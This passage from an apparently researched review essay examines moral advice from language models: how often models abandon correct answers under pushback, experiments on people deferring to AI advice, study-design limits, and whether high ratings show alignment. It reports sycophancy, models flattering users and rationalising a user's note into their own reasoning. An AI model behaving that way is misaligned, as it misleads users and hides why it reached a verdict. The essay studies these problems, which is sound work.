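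A = BCR / HCR.

A model that can tell good corrections from bad ones has an A well above 1. On factual questions GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its mistakes and abandoned 6.4% of its correct answers, so its A was about 3.3. On moral questions the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, for an A of about 1.2. The averages for all nine models, with the strongest notes and no extra instructions, were:

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
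|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the official answer before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Harmful compliance rate | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Beneficial compliance rate | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Compliance asymmetry (average of the nine ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow good corrections more often than bad ones on factual questions, but are "direction-blind" on moral questions, following both equally often. The evidence for the factual finding is weaker than the average suggests. Three of the nine models followed bad corrections more often than good ones on factual questions. The difference between the average ratios of good to bad corrections followed, 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones, was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

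The first row of the table shows a deeper problem with the moral half. The models agreed with the official answers 50.3% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed 48.6% of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50%. Even on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that the models matched the official answer only 51% of the time. Either the models weren't responding to the content of the questions in this format, or the official answers no longer corresponded to the questions after the researchers recast them as a choice between two options.

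In both cases, we should expect a ratio near 1 from arithmetic. If someone had picked the official answers by tossing a coin, a model couldn't tell "helpful" notes from "misleading" ones and would follow both equally often. Kim and Flanigan say they treat the official answers only as a reference point, not as moral truth. But a reference point unrelated to the models' own judgements can't show whether they know good moral corrections from bad ones.

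When a strongly worded note contradicted a model's moral answer without giving a new reason, the model switched about 37% of the time. GPT-4o switched about 14% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 65%. These rates don't depend on which answers are counted as correct. Deferring to experts isn't always a mistake, but a user can cite experts who don't exist.

Asking the models to reason first made matters worse, raising both rates on moral questions to about 51%. The researchers also classified 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had given up a correct answer. In 82% of the moral ones, the model had made the note part of its argument. One model, for example, reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted at work, which suggested that it was morally acceptable. A rater who saw only that argument could not tell that the verdict came first. Telling the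 models to ignore outside opinion cut both rates to about 17%, so they changed their answers less often but were no better at judging when to change them.

These are mostly older models. Isley and colleagues tested whether a model goes easier on people who tell their own story, and found little or no such bias in Claude Sonnet 5 by default. But Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

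### Why the ratings still count for something

Agreement among many people is some evidence that a moral judgement is correct, because ethics has no measuring instruments and philosophers test their theories partly against judgements about cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave weight only to "considered judgements", excluding those people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

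Under Rawls's filter, the preference of Aharoni's 286 raters for GPT-4's explanations deserves some weight, because they had nothing to gain from deciding why it is wrong to shoot a dog. Cheng's participants had an obvious interest in the answer, because they were judging advice about their own behaviour or imagining that they were. The Reddit verdict that Cheng and colleagues used as a standard is the opinion of many strangers. Their experiments are therefore a reason to distrust ratings by the person receiving the advice, but much less of a reason to distrust ratings by disinterested outsiders.

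This complicates Terwiesch and Meincke's wish to ask the letter writers themselves. Letter writers know best whether advice is useful to them, but they may be especially biased about whether it is fair to their spouse. The pilot's raters imagined being the letter writer, so they may have shared a little of this bias.

Model advice may also be sound for reasons unrelated to its ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary model was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations, and their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked for predictions, 82% expected the chats to push people further toward their initial leaning. The most likely explanation is that even sycophantic advice includes facts and objections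 that the user had overlooked. The shift was about the same in moral and non-moral tasks, although nobody could measure accuracy in the moral ones.

Expert scores agreed with lay preferences in Choi and colleagues' experiment but showed little connection with them on *MoReBench*, so they don't settle whether advice that people rate higher is more likely to be correct.

Preferences are most informative when raters choose the answer that pleases them less. If people who have behaved badly choose the answer that criticizes their behavior, flattery can't explain their choice, and the answer probably has some other merit.

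## Do people follow good moral advice more than bad?

Ratings show what people say about advice, but advice can also change people's own judgements. If people recognise good advice, it should change their judgements more than bad advice does. In most experiments so far, people resist plainly absurd advice, but plausible advice sways them about as much whether or not it comes with reasons.

### ChatGPT on both sides of the trolley problem

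For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after its release. They worded the question in several ways and started a new conversation each time. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it, all with fluent but fairly shallow arguments. The researchers kept three answers on each side.

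They then recruited 1,851 US residents and gave each one of the six answers, along with either the trolley problem or the footbridge problem. Some people read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

People were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read advice in favour of it. This happened in both dilemmas, whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human adviser, and in the footbridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority's judgment. The stated source made little difference, although the human adviser may have had somewhat more influence in the footbridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

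The researchers' conclusion that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgement is too strong, because the dilemma divides philosophers, and someone's judgement has not obviously got worse when they move from one defensible verdict to another. But people followed the advice even though the answer each of them read was chosen at random, and so gave them no information about which verdict was right.

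Many people followed the advice without noticing its influence. When the researchers asked whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. That figure alone is weak evidence, since the advice may have changed only one judgement in five. The judgements people said they would have made without advice are better evidence. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these judgements should have been similar across groups, but they leaned towards the advice each group had read, in most cases as strongly as the judgements people actually gave.

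The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. They preregistered this rule, but people who follow advice may remember it better, which would inflate the measured effect.

### A verdict without reasons

Each of those answers contained a verdict and arguments for it, and either could have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl separated the two in an experiment with 1,269 people and a single sacrificial dilemma (*Justification optional*, 2026). Some people read only a recommendation, and others read one with a short justification. They accepted the advice no more readily when it came with a justification, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a human adviser.

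The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who wants to stop agonising needs an answer more than the reasons for it. Human advisers can offer a way out too, but chatbots offer one on almost any question.

### Promises, laptops and sentient machines

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants living in the UK advice written by GPT-4o on everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then discovers that it could sell for $300 online.

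In the first study, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas. Some got only altruistic advice (keep the promise) and others only egoistic advice (take the $300). The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT-4o or to Frederick Shields, who was presented as having a PhD in philosophy. People then marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

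People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points more egoistically than those who read altruistic advice. Nobody answered without advice, so this gap could come mostly from one of the two groups. The adviser's identity made no reliable difference to the answers, though people still considered the human more reliable, as in other studies of labelled advice. They also rated the egoistic advice much lower in quality than the altruistic advice, at 39 against 79 out of 100.

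The second study tested whether an adviser's record affects whether people follow its advice. First, 490 people gave their own view of a dilemma, then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. The useless version told somebody with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, people rated the useless version's advice −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the useful version's 38. Everyone then read competent advice on the original dilemma, supposedly from the same AI, and answered again.

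The table shows the average change in people's answers that the researchers' statistical model implies. Positive numbers are shifts towards altruism.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The egoistic advice had the same effect whether the AI had just been helpful or ridiculous, and the difference for altruistic advice could easily be due to chance. Egoistic advice probably moved people further because most already leaned towards altruism, which left more room to move the other way.

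In the third study, 663 people first used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received egoistic advice of one of three kinds:

- *Good reasons.* The advice argued, for example, that the extra $100 could pay for education or a future upgrade.
- *No reasons.* A blunt recommendation came with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to match the length of the other versions.
- *Absurd reasons.* The advice warned that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

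The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards egoism. The absurd advice moved them about 7 points away from egoism, the opposite of what it recommended. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and urge caution in interpreting it. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may have come from people reconsidering on their own.

Advice with good reasons was not reliably more persuasive than advice with none. The published averages imply that people's answers shifted by about 10 points with good reasons and about 7 without. The margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 4 points either way, so the reasons may have added nothing or roughly doubled the effect. There is stronger evidence that a recommendation alone was enough to change people's answers.

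Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately, using a rule of thumb the researchers call "seems good enough". Under this rule, people follow a recommendation because the AI made it, unless something in the answer is obviously wrong.

Even the version without reasons, though, reminded people that a buyer online would pay $300, and anyone could work out why that mattered. The version with good reasons mostly elaborated on the same fact. So the study shows that spelling out an obvious reason adds little. A reason the reader hadn't thought of might add more.

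### An experiment in which reasons seemed to matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report the opposite result from a Moscow laboratory. Participants answered 18 dilemmas after hearing a synthetic voice they believed was an autonomous AI system. Its verdicts went against common moral norms on 12 of them. One group heard only the verdicts, and another also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to the principle of double effect. A third group joined a video call in which six accomplices of the researchers all gave the same answers.

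According to the researchers, the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six accomplices did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none (d = 0.80). People on the video call often agreed with the group aloud and then wrote down a different answer. Their spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time, compared with 3% or less in the two AI groups, so any people the AI influenced probably believed the answers they gave.

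The main measure is hard to interpret, however. The researchers compared each person's answers with those of a control group that had heard no advice, and counted closeness to that group as conformity. But anyone persuaded by the AI's unusual verdicts should have moved away from the control group. Taken literally, the scores mean that reasons made people conform less, though the researchers may simply have misdescribed their measure. The experiment was also small, with about 40 people per group.

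If the result holds up, it may still fit with "seems good enough". A verdict that offends common norms looks like a malfunction when it is given without reasons, and several people who had heard no reasons told interviewers that the AI needed more training. A short justification might have removed that suspicion.

### Advice that people resist

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found in four experiments that AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive. The direction of the advice mattered much more than its source.

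In the first experiment, 1,168 people, mostly students in Germany, faced nine choices that ranged from whether to take a train or a bus to matters of life and death. ChatGPT wrote the advice, which came with a short explanation, and Wolff attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. Without advice, the typical chance of choosing the duty-based option was about 42%. Duty-based advice raised it to 56% when the source was an AI and 57% when it was a human. Utilitarian advice should have lowered it, but the chance was 42% with an AI source and 44% with a human one, about the same as without advice.

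People's choices matched the advice 55% of the time when it came from the AI and 54% when it came from the human. Which option the advice favoured was random, so people who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. The advice therefore had little overall influence.

The second experiment, with 754 people, used everyday dilemmas. Altruistic and egoistic advice both influenced people's choices, and people followed the altruistic advice more. But Wolff counted any choice that matched the advice as following it, including choices people would have made anyway, so advice to choose the more popular option had an advantage on this measure.

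Wolff then gave people advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, people's decisions depended on what the advice said and how helpful they found it, not on who gave it. In the last experiment, people decided, received advice and decided again. They often changed their decision when the advice opposed it, particularly if their first decision was utilitarian.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but it had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

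So people do filter advice, but probably by how well it fits what they already accept. Advice to keep a rule against killing, or to be generous, agrees with common norms. This filter would stop a chatbot from talking most people into cruelty, but it would also block sound advice that is unpopular.

A longer conversation can lead people to accept moral advice they would otherwise reject. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from duties and one that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. Each version, including the utilitarian one, moved people towards its own principles. Afterwards the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their leaning towards duties and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later the differences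 were still 0.53 and 0.73.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants received a model's counterarguments to whatever verdict they had given. 32% reversed their verdict on the trolley problem and 37% on the footbridge problem.

### Is it wrong to take a moral view on someone's word?

Landes and colleagues find this pattern worrying because philosophers disagree about *moral deference*, which means adopting a moral view because somebody else holds it, without seeing for yourself why it is true. Deference is normal on other subjects. Most people believe there are more than four phases of matter because physicists say so. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because your priest or ethics professor says it is, even if they are right.

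The philosopher Robert Howell argues against moral deference in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014). Howell imagines a service that answers any moral question correctly. Its users would do the right thing, but their new beliefs would have little connection to their feelings or their other beliefs. A person who learned from it that eating meat is wrong might feel nothing about the animals and not know whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. On this view, relying on the service either shows a lack of virtue or makes virtue harder to acquire.

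David Enoch replies to such critics in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that if you know someone else judges a kind of question more reliably than you do, trusting your own judgement puts the people your decision affects at greater risk of being wronged. It would be self-indulgent, in his view, to impose that risk on them for the sake of your own moral understanding.

Enoch's argument is stronger when a decision is urgent and any harm would fall mainly on other people. Howell's matters more over a lifetime, because a person who always asks for advice will be badly prepared when nobody is there to give it. But Enoch's argument justifies deferring to an adviser only if you have reason to think the adviser is more reliable than you are. The people in Landes and colleagues' second study had just watched AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance, yet they followed its later advice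 as readily as those who had seen it do well. Both philosophers therefore have grounds to object to that deference.

Landes and colleagues add that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because it has no concern for truth. A good reason is still good whoever gives it, but on their view a model's verdict without reasons counts for little. This goes too far, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly rely on it because its readings have proved accurate. The real difficulty is that nobody has an equally good way to check a model's moral verdicts.

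### Following advice and judging it

People can tell good advice from bad better than their behaviour suggests. In Landes and colleagues' third study, participants rated AdviceAI highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none and lowest when it gave absurd ones. They also said the good reasons made them rethink more. Yet their answers shifted by a similar amount whether AdviceAI gave good reasons or none. Asking people to rate advice seems to make them examine it more closely than they do when only deciding what to do.

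Advice can also change people's moral judgements without their rating it as more convincing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and other scenarios with a chatbot that had no such instructions. Only the instructed chatbot changed their judgements, making them stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions, and the change was larger two weeks later. But people rated the two chatbots equally convincing and did not realise that one of them was trying to persuade them.

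These experiments did not test the most important kind of bad advice, an otherwise fluent answer with one serious flaw, which is what most bad advice from a current model would look like. Landes and colleagues' study compared ordinary, sensible reasons with bad ones involving aliens and fortune-telling squirrels. Researchers who compare ethicists' and laypeople's ratings of original answers and versions with a serious flaw added could also measure how much each version changes people's minds, with a control group that answers twice without advice. If the flawed version changed minds just as much as the original, its readers would have missed a serious mistake.

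## How far do the results extend beyond the dilemmas, raters and models tested?

Each of these experiments samples dilemmas, raters and language models. Researchers usually recruit hundreds of raters and report how much the result might change with different ones. But most use between 10 and 50 dilemmas and only one or two models, and choosing different dilemmas or models could change the result more than adding a few hundred raters would.

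### Would GPT-4 beat Appiah on 20 other columns?

Aharoni and colleagues used 10 scenarios, Meincke and colleagues used 20 dilemmas, and Howe's and Dillion's teams used 50 each. A small set of dilemmas can favour either side by luck, which matters most when the results are close, as they were between GPT-4 and Appiah.

In the unlabelled group of the Wharton experiment, people chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated share for an average dilemma is 54%, or 0.169 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0 means an even split). A log-odds value x converts to a share as 1 / (1 + e^−x). The estimated standard deviation of the preference between dilemmas is 0.617 in log-odds, based on the labelled and unlabelled groups together.

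| Dilemma | Log-odds | Share choosing GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | −1.065 | 26% |
| One below | −0.448 | 39% |
| Average | 0.169 | 54% |
| One above | 0.786 | 69% |
| Two above | 1.403 | 80% |

GPT-4's lead over Appiah varies from dilemma to dilemma by much more than its average size. If the lead follows a bell curve across dilemmas, Appiah's advice would be rated higher on about four in ten of them.

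If the researchers had drawn another 20 columns, Appiah would have had about a one in five chance of getting the higher average rating, even with unlimited raters in both experiments. The model's average lead over 20 dilemmas varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 0.617 / √20 = 0.138, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.138 × √2 = 0.195. For Appiah to be rated higher in the second set, the model's average lead only has to be more than 0.169 below its lead in the first.

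A wide lead is much more likely to hold on new dilemmas. Howe and colleagues' raters chose GPT-4 over the advice columnists about 73% of the time, or 0.99 in log-odds. If preferences varied as much across their dilemmas as across Appiah's, the columnists would win on only about one dilemma in twenty, and GPT-4 would almost certainly win again on a new set of 50. The effect of labelling the sources also looks steadier across dilemmas than the preference itself, since Meincke and colleagues found no dilemma on which the labels had an unusual effect.

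The choice of scenarios can also shift a result in a known direction. Half of Aharoni and colleagues' scenarios were breaches of custom, and GPT-4 had a smaller lead on these, so a set made up only of moral transgressions would probably have produced a bigger lead.

Later researchers have used more dilemmas. Choi and colleagues collected 307 and had people compare human and model proposals on 100 of them. However, GPT-5 helped produce most of the new dilemmas, writing half of these from film plots and expanding the options in the rest. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage on dilemmas it had helped write, although Claude and Qwen beat the human writers too.

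### Problems that arrive already sorted

*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AI conference AAAI, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 37 (54%) used artificial dilemmas, 24 (35%) used staged everyday scenarios, and only 14 (20%) used real-world cases, with some papers using more than one kind. Almost all gave the model a case whose morally relevant facts somebody had already picked out. In the one exception the survey found, the model had to find those facts in a raw stream of information. Snoswell and colleagues write that giving the model the relevant facts means doing "99% of the work on behalf of the model".

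The advice studies compare well with the rest of the field because newspaper letters and forum posts are more realistic than trolley problems. But letter writers have chosen what to mention, while someone describing a quarrel to a chatbot may leave out the most important fact or mention it only late in the message.

Cases that present only the relevant facts make advisers who reason well but miss things look better than they are. Several older models did worse when Kilov and colleagues mixed the relevant facts in with irrelevant details, though Lazar's later tests suggest that strong models have largely overcome this problem. Nobody has yet tested whether columnists and ethicists would do better than current models on cases where the adviser has to pick out the relevant facts.

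### One reply stands for the whole model

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Krügel and colleagues got ChatGPT to argue both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Yet Howe's, Aharoni's and Meincke's teams used only one GPT-4 reply per dilemma, and Howe's and Aharoni's teams kept the first reply.

For any one dilemma, this could help or hurt the model. It also affects the calculation above. In the analysis, an unusually weak reply from GPT-4 looks the same as a dilemma that doesn't suit GPT-4, and an unusually weak reply from Appiah looks the same as a dilemma that does. Some of the spread of 0.617 may therefore be chance variation in the replies. Researchers could separate this variation from the effect of the dilemmas by collecting several replies to each one.

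Models' choices also depend on how the request is worded. Choi and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between the two original options in a dilemma, a compromise and a reframing, and repeated the task with five versions of the instructions. GPT-4o picked the compromise or the reframing 56% of the time when told to consider ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution, but 41% when told to consider ethics alone. All 12 models picked these alternatives less often with neutral instructions than with the original wording.

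The form of the task can affect how large the difference between strong and weak models appears. Zhu and Lazar also tested four small models. When the models wrote ordinary analyses, the small ones scored 54% to 58% against the philosophers' criteria, well below the leading models. When the models wrote lists of criteria instead, the small ones covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the leading ones. Testing only the lists could therefore make a model small enough for a laptop seem to understand ethics about as well as GPT-5.4.

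Aharoni and colleagues recommended that later researchers vary the prompt, collect several replies to each version, repeat this over time and test more than one model. The live chats in Maier and colleagues' experiment come closest to following the recommendation to collect several replies, because ChatGPT-5.5 wrote new ones for every participant. But all the chats concerned a single decision about a donation.

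### Columns the model may already have read

If a model's training data included an Ethicist column, the model may have learned Appiah's answer and readers' reactions to it. The 50 letters in Howe and colleagues' study dated from November 2019 to June 2023, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its training data could have included some of them. Meincke and colleagues point out the same problem in the study by Dillion's team, whose Ethicist letters came from a period that partly overlaps with GPT-4o's training data.

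Overlap would usually help the model, because it could draw on points that took a philosopher days to work out or avoid ones that annoyed readers. But if the model merely repeated Appiah's advice, this would make their ratings more similar and could hide a real advantage for either one.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows that results on familiar material can be misleading. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two other models closely matched people's moral ratings of 30 known scenarios. The researchers then changed the meaning by altering a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. The models were fairly weak and rated actions rather than giving advice, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 was repeating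 memorized advice to letter writers.

Meincke and colleagues used only columns published after GPT-4's release, to avoid testing the model on columns it might have seen in training. *When AI Gives Advice* reports a check on 20 forum posts from November 2025, too recent for GPT-4o to have seen. GPT-4o's replies again scored higher than the top-rated human comments on every scale. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the raters were three of the paper's own authors.

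Dilemmas that are new to one model may be in the training data of later ones. Current models were probably trained on the columns used in the Wharton experiment and on articles about it, so anyone repeating the study today would need new letters.

### Raters from one country, with somebody else's problem

Aharoni and colleagues used only American raters, and mention that these raters may favour models whose training text over-represents dominant Western views. The human writers were also Western, which limits the model's advantage, but neither they nor the model had to write for readers elsewhere.

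Later samples are broader, though each has its own narrowness:

- The 61 people who compared proposals for Choi and colleagues held 10 nationalities, but 50 of them were British, American, Canadian or Australian. All were native English speakers with a degree, and all had done at least five AI evaluation tasks before. Such people may have tastes close to those of the workers whose choices train the models.
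- The clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* rated advice from a Swedish newspaper, but the advice was psychological.
- *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* covered 12 countries, but its comparison was of trust in human and AI advisers, which blind ratings of their texts don't measure.

Most raters also didn't have the problem they were reading about, and Meincke and colleagues' raters only imagined having it. Outsiders may prefer a tidy plan that the person with the problem would find cold. There is a hint of this in *When AI Gives Advice*. Its raters preferred the models' structured, coach-like replies to forum comments, but in a survey that asked 148 undergraduates to imagine taking a personal problem to a chatbot, many ranked a friendly companion or an ordinary chatbot above a coach.

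Ratings also depend on what raters are asked to imagine. In the same paper, about 160 people whose jobs involve giving advice ranked four replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for how much good the advice would do if the person followed it for months. The models' lead over the forum comments was larger in the second ranking.

Cheng's and Maier's teams used raters with something at stake, which avoids the bias of uninvolved raters but introduces another, because people like being flattered. A study needs ratings from both the person with the problem and outsiders, reported separately.

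### One letter, one answer

Of the 69 papers reviewed in *Beyond Verdicts*, 66 used fixed test cases, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. The advice studies also lack such tests.

Judging advice by a single reply takes away one of a good human adviser's main advantages, the chance to ask questions. It also hides a weakness of some models, which give way when a user keeps pushing, as the small OpenAI model in Naveed and Fain's experiment did. Both effects make the model look better than it might in conversation. But a model that would have asked an excellent question also gets no credit for it.

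Aharoni and colleagues used single answers because they wanted tight control over what raters saw. They also argued that many people use chatbots like a search engine, asking one question and getting one reply.

Maier and colleagues' live chats show that a model can keep its lead over several turns of conversation. The human advisers were laypeople, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a priest, a therapist or an ethicist would compare.

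### Ten questions and one good impression

GPT-4's lead on seven of Aharoni and colleagues' ten questions does not amount to seven separate findings, because the answers were correlated. Their reliability coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, shows how strongly. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With k = 10 and α = 0.82, r is about 0.32. Averaging ten questions that overlap this much removes only as much noise as averaging

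10 / (1 + 9 × 0.32) ≈ 2.6

unrelated questions. The ten scales therefore carry roughly the information of two or three. Some of the overlap is legitimate, because an explanation that is more rational probably is more intelligent too. The calculation can't separate that from a general glow.

Correlated scales make a lead look broader without making it larger. Howe and colleagues' second survey may have the same problem, since each person answered all five questions about a single pair of texts and GPT-4's share was between 69% and 77% on every question. If the general impression comes mainly from the prose, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues, style could raise the ratings on every scale at once.

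More specific questions help. Choi and colleagues' raters judged moral acceptability and feasibility separately, and GPT-5's reframings scored highest on acceptability but not on feasibility. *When AI Gives Advice* recommends choosing a few main outcomes in advance and treating the other scales as descriptive. Researchers could also ask each rater only one question, so that a high rating for intelligence can't raise their rating for fairness.

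### Have researchers repeated the results with current models?

Most of the rating studies used models released between 2022 and 2024, from davinci-002 to GPT-4o. Meincke and colleagues' paper came out in March 2026, but the advice in it dates from 2023.

The preference also held in three more recent experiments. ChatGPT-5.5 beat lay advisers in Maier and colleagues' live chats, and GPT-5 beat the top forum comments in *When AI Gives Advice*, though the older GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5. Choi and colleagues' raters also preferred the newer models' compromises to human ones. Each of the three models won 57% or 58% of these comparisons overall, and the human writers won 29%.

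The preference for advice from models over advice from ordinary people has held up with newer models. It is less clear whether the preference has grown, because no team has compared GPT-4 and a 2026 model with the same human answers. Zhu and Lazar used current models on a large set of moral dilemmas, but a model did the scoring and no people rated the advice.

The comparison with experts most needs repeating. None of these newer experiments compared a model with a professional ethicist in a blind rating. The best evidence is still GPT-4's near-tie with Appiah and GPT-4o's slight lead over him, and both results involve only one columnist.

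### What a stronger study would need

Money spent on more dilemmas buys more certainty than money spent on more raters. The Wharton figures show by how much. With D dilemmas and R raters who judge five dilemmas each, the variance of the average preference in log-odds is roughly

0.617² / D + 0.668² / R + 4 / (5R).

The first term is the variation between dilemmas. The second is the variation between raters, which Meincke and colleagues put at a standard deviation of 0.668. The third is the random variation in each nearly even choice. The square root of their sum is the standard error, and 1.96 times that is the usual 95% margin of error.

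| Dilemmas | Raters | Margin of error on GPT-4's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 212 | About 8 points either way |
| 20 | 2,120 | About 7 points |
| 200 | 212 | About 4 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | About 3.5 points |

The first row shows the unlabelled group as the researchers tested it. Using ten times as many dilemmas would have nearly halved the margin, but adding raters in the same proportion would barely have narrowed it.

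A stronger study would therefore use at least 100 unedited dilemmas from people currently facing them, written after the tested models finished training. Several current models would each answer several times, and several ethicists and experienced advisers would also answer, since one columnist can't represent a profession. Both the models and the human advisers would be able to ask questions before giving a recommendation.

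A study to test how far the results extend would collect ratings of the advice from the people with the dilemmas, uninvolved lay raters in several countries, and a panel of ethicists large enough to analyse separately. The analysts would let the language model's lead in ratings vary by dilemma, rater and reply. Some months later, the researchers would ask the people with the dilemmas what they did and whether they regret it.

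The human advisers' time would be the main expense. Three ethicists who each spent half an hour on each of 100 dilemmas would need 150 hours in total, not including the time needed to rate their advice.

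## Is a high rating evidence that a model is aligned?

A high rating is weak evidence of alignment, because it takes three inferences to get from one to the other:

1. People rate the model's advice highly, so the advice is good.
2. The advice is good, so the model has good moral judgement.
3. The model has good moral judgement, so it will act well.

Any of these can fail even if the other two hold. Raters themselves seem reluctant to conclude that a computer could be morally better than a person. When Aharoni and colleagues asked raters how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

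### Training for approval

People can rate poor advice highly because it is fluent or flattering, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Ratings of language models are harder still to interpret, because developers train the models to write replies that people prefer, and blind ratings measure nearly the same thing. A high rating shows that this training worked, and the training could work even if the model's moral judgement is unsound.

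Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If "sound" and "unsound" refer to the model's judgement, then

odds of sound after the rating = odds before × P(high rating | sound) / P(high rating | unsound).

The table uses invented figures and assumes that we start with even odds.

| | Sound models that get high ratings | Unsound models that get high ratings | Chance of soundness after a high rating | Chance of soundness after a low rating |
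|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained for approval | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Trained for approval | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

For the models trained for approval, a high rating raises the probability that a model is aligned only from 50% to 53%, because nearly all of them get one. A low rating is still almost as informative as before.

The result depends mostly on the 85%, and nobody has measured the real figure. That figure is unlikely to be small, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies higher than replies that agreed with the community's verdict.

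Approval training may also improve a model's judgement. If people mostly prefer sound advice, a model trained on their preferences will learn to give more of it, and we should think it more likely than not that the model is aligned before we see its rating. But that confidence comes from our beliefs about the training, and the rating still adds little to it.

Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that training a neural network can reinforce a behaviour but provides no way to examine whether the norm behind it is justified. Richter also thinks that people need resistance to develop critical judgement, such as a friend or teacher who questions their ideas. Approval training may remove this resistance if people give lower ratings to advisers who challenge them.

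### Mature moral language in 13 models

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* raises the same doubt about moral explanations. It argues that training models for approval rewards talk of human rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so a model learns to talk this way about any dilemma, whether or not such principles guide its choices.

Researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas, such as the trolley problem and one about a broken promise. They worded each request in three ways and collected more than 600 replies. A language model then assigned each reply to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

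| Kohlberg's stages | What the reasons appeal to | Model replies | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Punishment and self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3 and 4 | Other people's expectations and rules | 13% | 65% |
| 5 and 6 | Abstract principles | 86% | 20% |

If models developed moral reasoning as people do, small models should reason at lower stages than large ones, but the differences were slight. All 13 models averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, including the smallest, Ministral 8B, at 5.17. Averages also varied little by dilemma, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it.

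Some of this argument is weak. The researchers treat the steady stages as a sign that models aren't reasoning about the particular dilemma. But someone who always appeals to principles would get the same stage every time, even if their principles and conclusions differed from one dilemma to the next. The human baseline is also doubtful because it relies partly on the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars that collected people's choices but not their reasons. And there is no obvious reason why a model that learns from adults' writing would have to pass through a child's stages first.

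The experiment also does not prove that approval training is the cause. Models tuned for programming used a sparser moral vocabulary, as the theory predicts, but the type of training had no reliable effect on the Kohlberg stage of their reasoning (p = 0.065). The researchers accept that their evidence is correlational, and that it may be circular because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say.

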